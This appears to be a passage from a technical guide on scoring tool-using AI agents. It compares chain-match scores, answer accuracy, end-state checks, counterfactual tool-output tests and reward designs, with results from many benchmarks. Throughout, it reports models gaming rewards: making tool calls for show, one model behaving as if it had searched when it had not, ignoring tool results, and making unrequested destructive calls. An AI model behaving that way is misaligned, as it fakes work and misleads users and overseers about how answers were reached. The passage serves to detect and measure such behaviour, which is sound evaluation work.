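A later check on 203 questions of all types found a lower rate of 5.7%, but 18 reversals. On another benchmark, MCPEval, the rate was 6.0% and only one pair changed places. MCPEval also has a yes/no score that already rejects extra calls.

Feng and colleagues report that GPT-4o, which ranks first under the repaired score, answered 45.8% of the image questions correctly, compared with 54.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-4o made 0.88 times as many calls as the experts on these questions, and DeepSeek-V3.1 made 1.80 times as many. The repaired score ranks models more accurately by how exactly they reproduce the experts' chain, but it doesn't measure how well they answer.

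Feng and colleagues also gave models each question in two versions, one of which included a description of how to solve it. With the description, Tool-Exact-Match rose for all 13 models, but accuracy rose for only seven. GPT-5's Tool-Exact-Match rose from 45.0% to 46.0%, while its accuracy fell from 66.0% to 62.4%. A closer match is to be expected, since the description gives away the experts' route. The higher scores show that the models followed the method, but on these questions following it didn't reliably lead to better answers.

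Faults like the one in Tool-Exact-Match are easy to find before running a model. A benchmark builder can write a few traces by hand, decide what score each deserves, and compare it with the score the formula gives. The traces should include the reference chain, three versions of it with an extra call at the beginning, middle or end, one with a missing call, one with a repeated call, and an empty trace.

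### Calls made for show

Even a well-designed chain score measures only the calls a model made, not how it used the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Proof-of-Use*, which looks at research agents, models that search the web and other sources over many steps. They use the term "tool-call hacking" for a model that earns high training rewards with well-formed calls and right answers, although its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. One symptom is that the model settles on a single tool or a fixed pattern of calls, but this is weak evidence on its own because one tool may be enough for many questions. Stronger evidence is that the answer stays the same when someone changes the tool's results in a way that should affect it.

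*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) describes a test in which six models had to use a tool to look up patient records section by section. The researchers altered the records and scored whether the models' answers reflected the change. All six models made between 7.0 and 8.3 calls per case and looked up similar information. But the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.273, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.050, the same as it did without the tool. A score based on which sections the models read would have shown little difference between them.

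A model can also look up the wrong thing and then act as though it had the right evidence. In an example from *From Evidence to Action* (2026), an agent looks up one charge on a customer's account and then refunds another. The refund may be allowed and go through, but nothing the agent looked up supports it. An F1 over function names would miss this error, but matching the arguments would catch it, because the reference chain would contain a look-up of the refunded charge.

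Checking a tool call's arguments doesn't detect when a model makes exactly the right call and ignores the result. Guo and colleagues had a language model label runs by whether the tool's output was new to the tested model, reliable, and used in its answer. They also checked a random 40% of the runs by hand. Many of the runs where the tool seemed to contribute were on questions that the models could answer without it. Labels like these show that an answer agrees with the tool's result, but not that the model needed that result.

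Changing the result is a stronger test. In the line 12 task, the harness could return 0.93 instead of 0.97. A model that uses the result should now answer "yes", because 0.93 is below the limit of 0.95. Returning 0.96 would be useless, since the answer would still be "no". The altered value must also be plausible and fit the other results, or a careful model may rightly reject it.

Ma and colleagues build a similar test into training. After each search, the model must state whether the results were helpful and cite the passages it relied on. It gets +1 if the citations are valid and consistent with that statement, and −1 otherwise. Since a model could cite a passage without using it, the program also damages the cited passage and measures whether the model's probability of calling it helpful falls. If that probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the reward is 0.6.

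Ma and colleagues studied only tools that retrieve information. They argue that the contribution of code and mathematics tools is easier to observe, because a wrong value or an error shows up directly. That is probably true for many calculations. But in the PHREEQC tests, models ran a working chemistry simulator and gave some right answers without seeing the correct value, so simulation tests also need to check whether the tool contributed to the answer.

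### Chain scores and answer scores as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. Training can therefore teach a model to regularly exploit a scoring loophole that few models would find by chance.

If the reward for the 100 questions about disconnected lines depended only on the answer, a model that always answered "no" would average 0.90, while one that simulated every time with 85% accuracy would average 0.85. Training would therefore discourage the model from using the simulator. If the answers were hard to guess, training would instead encourage simulation, because the model would need it to get any reward.

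If right answers are too rare, though, the model may learn nothing useful. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) reports an attempt to train a model to search a database of linked facts, rewarding it only when its answer matched exactly. By the end of training, none of its 3,531 test outputs had a valid format. The researchers had adapted a published training recipe to their own software, so this result doesn't show that the original recipe fails.

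Developers often add a reward for correct formatting. Ma and colleagues give the usual form:

reward = λ × format + (1 − λ) × answer

Suppose λ is 0.2 and a model gets the full format reward for any well-formed call. Making one pointless call and always answering "no" then earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.92, while running the full simulation earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.88. Training on this reward therefore teaches the model to make a call it doesn't need. Something similar may have happened with GPT-5.1. According to a passage that the forum user Jayjader attributes to OpenAI, a training bug rewarded superficial web-tool use, and the model began using its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched.

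Rewarding the calls themselves creates other loopholes. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* defines rewards for, among other things, the number of different kinds of tool a model uses and the share of its calls that return something. A model could maximize the first by calling one tool of each kind, and the second by repeating a search that works.

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained small models on chemistry questions with rewards computed from the reference chain. The questions need two to six tool calls, 3.15 on average. When the reward was recall alone, the model learned to call almost every tool, making 18.33 calls per question. Its recall reached 98.25%, but its precision was 19.70%, and in 97% of runs it used up its budget without answering. With an F1 reward, it made about as many calls as the reference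 chain contains and always finished.

The main experiment used an F1 score over calls and their arguments. Some models first trained on worked examples that each ended in a full written answer. The table shows results on 200 test questions, in percent. Tool F1 compares function names, Return F1 compares the values the calls returned, and the pass rate is the share of final answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct.

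| Model and training | Tool F1 | Return F1 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, untrained | 85.62 | 76.94 | 54.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, examples | 93.54 | 87.15 | 65.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, chain reward | 92.11 | 86.57 | 60.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, examples then chain reward | 95.76 | 88.89 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 51.25 | 35.60 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, examples | 94.75 | 88.22 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chain reward | 94.47 | 87.09 | 62.5 |
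| Llama-3.1-8B, examples then chain reward | 95.93 | 89.70 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 80.21 | 75.89 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, examples | 93.41 | 86.89 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, chain reward | 84.45 | 80.97 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, examples then chain reward | 95.68 | 89.44 | 68.0 |

The chain reward alone improved the answers of all three models, although it did not score those answers. Better tool calls evidently led to better answers. Worked examples raised the pass rate more, probably because the models also learned from them how to report a result.

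Adding the chain reward after the examples raised both F1 scores for every model. The pass rate rose by 2.5 to 3 points for the Qwen models but fell by 5.5 points for Llama, from 139 right answers to 128. With 200 questions, a difference of that size could be chance, so this is only weak evidence that the chain reward harmed Llama's answers. One Llama-based configuration of CheMatAgent, an older system that searches through many possible chains, had a lower Tool F1 (92.47%) and Return F1 (85.41%) than the newly trained model but a higher pass rate (72.2%). Part of CheMatAgent's training did score final answers.

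Most of the gap between a Return F1 of about 90% and a pass rate of 64% may come from comparing single calls with whole questions, rather than from models failing to use tool results. The trained Llama model obtained 89.35% of the expected values. If its errors were independent, the probability of getting every value right on a question with 3.15 calls would be 0.8935^3.15, or about 70%.

An F1 reward also discourages checking. On a four-call question, one extra call to verify a result lowers F1 from 1.00 to 0.89. If one of the four calls has a wrong argument, F1 is 0.75, and repeating the call correctly still raises it to 0.89. Dariani and colleagues saw their models repair failed calls after reading the error message, even though the worked examples contained only successful calls. But the reward gives a model no incentive to double-check a call that returned a plausible wrong value.

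Rewarding individual turns can also credit the wrong call. Suppose a model runs the power flow twice, once before and once after disconnecting line 12, and the reference chain has one such call. Matching either call to the reference gives the same total F1, but only the second call simulated the right network. Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar examined MatchTIR, a training method that pairs calls with the reference and rewards each turn based on that pairing. Its program breaks ties in favor of the earlier call, which here would reward the wrong simulation.

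Of the 800 runs in the study, 495 had more than one call, and in 93 of these, equally good pairings gave clearly different rewards to individual calls. These cases affected 20 groups of runs. In 14 of the groups, choosing another pairing could change whether a turn was encouraged or discouraged. The study didn't measure any effect on the finished model, and MatchTIR's public starter settings don't appear to enable the kind of reward the study examined.

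One possible remedy is to reward the answer along with the calls, though its success depends on how the program checks the answer. Dariani and colleagues tried a reward based half on the calls and half on whether the answer contained the exact expected values. The models reported 92% of the numbers to within 1%, but only 57% matched exactly, so they often lost reward for harmless rounding. Training was also less stable than with the other F1 rewards.

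Developers can also keep one score out of training and use it as a check, as the chemistry study did with the pass rate. The Llama model with the extra chain training had the higher Tool F1, but the one trained only on examples had the higher pass rate.

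## Combining checks on answers, tool calls and end states

A test can report several scores side by side or combine them into one pass-or-fail result. Every extra check takes work to build and introduces its own errors, so it's best to start with the claim the test has to support and add only the checks it requires.

### Matching the score to the claim

The table shows four claims that someone might make about a model, with the line 12 task in mind.

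| Claim | What to score | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers are right | Answer accuracy | How the model reached them |
| The model can carry out a simulation study | Required steps, with their arguments and results | Whether the model used the result |
| The model does the job without harm | End state, plus harmful calls that nobody requested | What the model told the user |
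| The user can rely on an answer | Supported answers, which are right and rest on the required steps | Whether the model would notice a faulty tool |

Answer accuracy is enough to support the first claim and sometimes the second. If the answer is a random three-digit number that only the tools can supply, a right answer is close to proof that the model made the calls. The test's builder still has to confirm this with a control run in which the model has no tools.

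Accuracy also suits a company that wants to know how often a system will answer its customers correctly, lucky guesses included. But the test questions must then be a fair sample of what customers ask. The skipping model from the earlier example simulates 40 of 100 questions, says "no" to the other 60, and scores 86% when 80% of the right answers are "no". If the network ages and only half of the right answers are "no", the same habits give

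accuracy = 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.68

A model that always simulates, with errors spread evenly over "yes" and "no" cases, would still score 85%.

### Matching tools, arguments and outputs

Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *T1-BENCH*, test customer-service agents in 25 settings, from flights to kayak rental, with 76 tools. A second language model plays the customer. A conversation passes only if it meets three conditions:

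1. The model made every tool call in the reference chain, counting repeated calls separately.
2. The model's calls contain all the reference arguments. For each reference call, the program looks at the model's call to the same tool that has the most arguments in common with it.
3. Every output that the reference calls produce also appears, exactly, among the outputs in the conversation.

In the line 12 task, a model that disconnected line 21 would fail the second condition. A model that ran the power flow before disconnecting line 12 would fail the third, because the lowest voltage would be that of the intact network, say 0.98, instead of 0.97. A model that made all the right calls but ignored the result in its reply would still pass, since no condition covers the reply.

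The benchmark also reports how reliably a model passes over repeated attempts. If c of n attempts pass, and C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n, then

Pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

Pass^K = C(c, K) / C(n, K)

Pass@K estimates the chance that at least one of K attempts passes, and Pass^K the chance that all of them do. A model that passes 6 of 10 attempts has a Pass@3 of 1 − 4/120, or 97%, and a Pass^3 of 20/120, or 17%. The table gives results for four of the 12 models.

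| Model | Tool F1 (%) | Pass@3 (%) | Pass^3 (%) | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 50.7 | 34.5 | 4.98 |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 92.6 | 61.3 | 41.1 | 4.95 |
| Gemma4-E2B-IT | 90.2 | 56.0 | 28.4 | 4.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.8 | 37.0 | 21.0 | 4.81 |

Opus had the highest tool F1 of all 12 models, but both Gemma models in the table were more likely to pass at least once. One missing call or wrong argument barely lowers F1 in a long conversation, but it makes the whole conversation fail under the pass rule.

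The helpfulness scores come from a language-model judge that read the conversations, including the tool calls. It rated GPT-5.4 close to the maximum, although the model passed all three attempts only about a fifth of the time. Either the judge is lenient or the pass rule rejects many good conversations, and we can't tell which from these figures.

The pass rule rejects valid routes that the reference chain leaves out. It also ignores extra calls because its first two conditions measure recall, so a model that books the right hotel and then books a second one can still pass.

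### Checking the end state first

Vaghasiya and colleagues, whose audit found many wrong verdicts in existing benchmarks, built a benchmark of their own called Tool-Veritas. It covers 16 areas, including banking, calendars and file systems, and scores a run in this order:

1. After each turn, a program checks a list of conditions on the environment, such as whether a file exists or a record has changed. If any required condition fails, the task fails.
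2. If a call returns an error, the model may read it and try again before the turn ends. The program records success on the first attempt separately from success after a repair.
3. A language-model judge then assesses what the program can't check, such as whether the model properly confirmed a booking to the user. The judge can't overrule a failed condition.

Six models attempted 70 tasks each. In 401 of the 420 runs (95.5%), Tool-Veritas gave the same verdict as experts who read the traces. It marked the other 19 as failures, while the experts accepted them.

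The experts accepted 365 of the 420 runs, so a scorer that passed everything would have agreed with them 86.9% of the time. The more impressive result is that Tool-Veritas failed all 55 runs that the experts rejected. However, 19 of the 74 runs it failed, about a quarter, were runs the experts had accepted. The language-model judge had almost no effect on the results, because 348 runs met the conditions and 346 passed overall. The agreement figure is therefore evidence for the conditions, but not much evidence for or against the judge.

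The benchmarks in the audit used other tasks and mostly other models, so their lower agreement rates don't allow a fair comparison, as Vaghasiya and colleagues also point out. An outside team would also need to repeat the review, since the researchers were assessing their own benchmark.

The test builder has to write conditions for every task, and if these leave out something that matters, a model that does nothing may pass. For line 12, the conditions could be that only this line is out of service and that a power-flow solution exists for the resulting network. The builder would also need a condition on the log of calls to check that the model read the voltage.

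### Counting calls by their effects

An end state can be correct even if the model did something unwelcome along the way, such as posting a message and then deleting it. Kovalenko and Redchych built CAREFUL-Bench to detect such actions in the multi-turn part of BFCL. It uses only saved runs.

The researchers first labeled BFCL's 128 functions by effect. A program ran each function in the simulated services and compared the state before and after, to check whether the function changes the state and whether repeating the call changes the state again. Two people and two language models then decided which functions are destructive, meaning that they delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act on a physical object. At least one of the four raters labeled 24 functions as destructive, and the researchers counted all 24.

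To score a saved run, the program repeats the run's calls one by one in the simulators, does the same with the reference chain, and compares the two. It counts destructive calls beyond those in the reference, repeated changes such as a second identical payment, and needless repeated look-ups. A run is safe if it passes BFCL's own checker and contains no extra destructive calls or repeated changes. Extra look-ups don't lower the score, so a model that checked its work on line 12 would keep full marks.

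On BFCL's 200 basic conversations, Llama-xLAM-2-8B scored 77.0% officially but 62.5% on this stricter measure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 dropped less, from 71.5% to 69.0%, and so overtook Llama-xLAM-2-8B. The 11 open models stayed in nearly the same order, though the gaps between them changed.

BFCL also penalizes models for asking permission. In the basic conversations, 322 of the 734 user turns have a reference chain that deletes, sends, books or pays without asking first. A model that asks fails the turn, because the scripted user never answers. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a user who answers, Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. But most of its questions were requests for clarification, not permission. It both succeeded and had every destructive call confirmed in only six of the 712 conversations that require such a call.

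The count of Haiku's unrequested destructive calls ranged from 70 to 201, depending on whose list of destructive functions the program used, although the rankings barely changed. The method also needs tools that can safely repeat every call, so it can't be used on a live booking site. Like BFCL's checker, it doesn't check what the model tells the user.

### Tracing the answer to a tool result

A reader can check whether an answer is supported by looking for its source in the trace. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for this check. Its Goal-Plan-Action (GPA) framework has several judges that each look for one kind of fault, and two of them help assess whether an answer is supported. The Logical Consistency judge gives its top score only if every statement is traceable to earlier data or instructions. The Tool Calling judge checks the tool-call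 arguments and whether the agent interpreted the results faithfully. Each judge gives a score from 0 to 3 and cites the steps where it found a problem.

Jia and colleagues tested the judges on 59 runs by research agents, in which experts had marked 281 errors. Together the judges found 267 of them (95%) and pointed to the right step for 241. A single judge looking for every kind of error found at most 154. False alarms matter too, because several judges have more chances to flag something. The Logical Consistency judge found 83% of the errors in its category, and 76% of its flags matched an error the experts had marked. Some of its other flags were real errors the experts had missed.

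These judges need no reference answer or chain, which makes them useful for open-ended tasks. But their verdicts vary somewhat between repeats, and they need instructions suited to the agent. With only general instructions, the Logical Consistency judge found 57.9% of the errors in its category. A traceable statement can still be wrong if the model simulated the wrong line and reported the result accurately.

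A program can trace values more predictably. The validator that Gurram wrote for calendar, weather, medical and shopping tasks extracts temperatures, dates, prices and other typed values from the answer. The answer must include every required value, and each value it mentions must come from the question or the correct tool result, or follow from that result by a simple step such as averaging or converting units. Values from a call about the wrong city don't count, so the validator catches answers that accurately report the wrong result.

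The details of the matching matter a lot. Gurram also tried a much cruder rule that withheld an answer if it contained any number missing from the tool results. Of the 62 GPT-4o-mini answers it withheld, only 24% were wrong, compared with 56% of the model's answers overall, so the rule did worse than withholding answers at random. This was partly because it counted list numbering and parts of dates as missing numbers.

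Neither kind of tracing is much use when the answer is only "no". The line 12 question should therefore require the lowest voltage as well as the verdict, so that a program can look for 0.97 in the result of the right simulation.

### How judges check arguments

A language-model judge can wrongly reject a correct tool-call argument if it can't see where the argument came from. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, describe a car-rental task in which the model passed on a vehicle number from an 8,560-character search result. The judges saw only the first 1,000 characters of that result, and the number appeared later. All four judges tested on this example rejected the argument.

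Seven judges were each set to accept 80% of correct tool-call arguments overall. On two benchmarks with multi-step tasks, they accepted correct values 23 to 36 percentage points less often when those values were not in the visible conversation. Showing the full history helped with values that had been cut off, but not with values that the judges had to infer. The judges also had trouble with default values, even when the function's description stated them in full.

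A controlled test hid the right value from the judges and left a wrong one in view. The judges' AUROC was at least 0.92 when they could see the right value, but fell to between 0.40 and 0.49, no better than chance (0.5), when they could not.

As a remedy, Ma, Wang and colleagues had a separate model read the full history and write down the expected value and its source, without seeing the value the agent proposed. Giving the judges this note raised AUROC on the hidden-value test to at least 0.98. But the judges also followed bad notes. When the researchers put a wrong value into otherwise good notes on two benchmarks, the judges' acceptance rate fell by 15 to 57 points for correct arguments and rose by 20 to 58 points for wrong ones.

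The study covered open models of up to 27 billion parameters and two specialized scoring models, so the strongest current models may do better. When arguments are numbers or identifiers, as in the line 12 task, a program can compare them without a judge.

### Changing a tool's result

Tracing shows that support for the answer was available, but not that the model relied on it, a limit that *From Evidence to Action* states for its own analysis of traces. The stronger test, changing the result, could run like this for line 12:

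1. Stop a run just before the tool returns the lowest voltage.
2. Continue it 20 times with the real value, 0.97, and 20 times with 0.93, which is below the limit. Change the value everywhere it appears.
3. Subtract the share of "yes" answers with the real value from the share with the changed one.

If the model outputs "yes" in 17 of 20 runs with 0.93 and in 1 of 20 with 0.97, the effect is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. The unchanged runs are necessary because a model's answers vary even when the input stays the same. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) sensibly recommends specifying beforehand which decisions should change and which should stay the same.

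In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on models that can crop and enlarge parts of a photo. They replaced every requested crop with one from elsewhere in the same photo. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on V*, a test of small visual details. The last column gives the share of runs with wrong crops that used up all their tool calls.

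| Model | No tools | Real crops | Wrong crops | Reached call limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |

DeepEyes and Thyme did about as well with the wrong crops as with the right ones, which Wang and colleagues call "Calling Without Looking". Qwen3-VL-8B lost 61 points with the wrong crops, but it scored 84.2% with no tools, so the loss doesn't measure how much it depended on the crops. It often detected that a crop was wrong and kept calling the tool for another until it reached the call limit. Forcing the models to answer at the limit recovered only part of the loss.

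A finer version of the test changes a single crop and keeps everything before it the same. Let g be the probability that the model gives to the right option minus the probability that it gives to the most likely wrong one. Then

evidence gain = g with the real crop − g with the wrong crop

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gain was close to zero in 56% of calls. However, in 64% of calls g was already above 0.95 before the model received the crop, which left almost no room for improvement. The average gain in the other calls was 0.55. A tool result that changes nothing may therefore mean that the model could already answer the question without it, and the no-tool control helps to identify such questions.

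Even a model trained to use its image tools faithfully may seldom change its answer when their output changes. In *CodeV* (2025), the trained model changed its final answer in about 8–10% of cases when the researchers masked, replaced or removed the returned images, compared with roughly 1–5% for the comparison models. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) applies the same idea to text by changing only the tool's result, mainly with a search tool and in a small trial with a calculator.

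Gurram instead changed an argument after the model had written its call, so a request for London's weather might return Manchester's. Of 516 answers that were right without the change, 55% became wrong with it. The change raised the error rate by 22.0 points under the validator's scoring, but by 2.5 points under that of a panel of three language-model judges, which were given only a description of each task.

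Whether a model is at fault for following a false tool result depends on what it had already seen. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines this in 1,191 customer-service runs with a planted fault. In one type of fault, the tool reports that it has changed a flight reservation when it hasn't. An agent that passes this on to the customer has ignored evidence only if it had already seen the unchanged reservation. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. That evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of these runs, and after it in the other 27.

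The changed-output test therefore needs a record of what information the model had received and when. It also multiplies the number of runs, so a builder may prefer to apply it to only a sample of the correct answers.

### Reporting the four counts

The easiest way to make a published score more informative is to split it by whether the model ran the required steps. For the line 12 questions, the required step is a successful power flow with only the named line disconnected. The table compares the model that skips simulations with one that always runs them.

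| Count out of 100 | Skipping model | Always simulates |
|---|---|---|
| Right, simulation run | 38 | 85 |
| Wrong, simulation run | 2 | 15 |
| Right, no simulation | 48 | 0 |
| Wrong, no simulation | 12 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 85% |
| Supported answers, at most | 38% | 85% |

The last row is an upper limit because a model can run the simulation and ignore the result. Tracing the reported voltage, or changing it in a sample of runs, would show how far the true figure is below the limit. The limit also depends on the list of required steps, so if the builder has overlooked a valid route, some of the 48 answers may be supported after all.

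With only 100 questions, each percentage needs an interval. Gurram uses the Wilson interval, which behaves well for small samples and for shares close to 0 or 1. For a share p of n questions, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is 78% to 91% for the skipping model's accuracy and 29% to 48% for the share of questions it both simulated and answered correctly. For its accuracy on the 40 questions it simulated, 38 of which it got right, the interval is 83% to 99%. These intervals treat the questions as a random sample of the kind of task the claim covers, so they can't correct for a set of 100 questions that all concern the same network.

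The no-tool score belongs beside these counts. If the skipping model always says "no" without tools, it scores 80%, so the simulator adds six points. The report should also say how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose that seven answers became right with the simulator and one became wrong. If changes in both directions were equally likely, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

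2 × (1 + 8) / 2⁸ = 0.07

This exact McNemar test leaves some doubt about whether the simulator helped. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) reports such a comparison for a model that searches for images and text. On 171 questions from the MMSearch benchmark, the model scored 14.6% without tools and 63.7% with them. It gained 86 right answers and lost 2, so the tools clearly helped.

An interval from a single run doesn't show how much a model's results vary when it repeats the same questions. When Kovalenko and Redchych compared pairs of runs by the same open models, under conditions that turned out to make no difference, 22 to 147 of 800 verdicts changed. A report should therefore give the results of several runs, along with Pass^K if users need the model to succeed every time. One full run of the 800 conversations cost $2.75 with Claude Haiku 5.5, and Kovalenko and Redchych estimate $193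 with Claude Fable 5.1.

Finally, builders should publish the traces with the exact versions of the tools, the prompts and the parser that reads the tool calls. The parser alone can change a score. Phi-4-mini scored zero in CAREFUL-Bench because BFCL's standard parser for the model found no valid call in its output.

Traces let other people apply checks that a benchmark's builders hadn't thought of, as CAREFUL-Bench does with saved BFCL runs. They also expose mistakes in the reference chains. Gurram found that the stored reference chain contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks, and rebuilt the expected calls from the questions. But for 12,673 of the 33,583 runs in that study, only the final answer and the number of steps had survived, so the validator couldn't check which tools the models had called.
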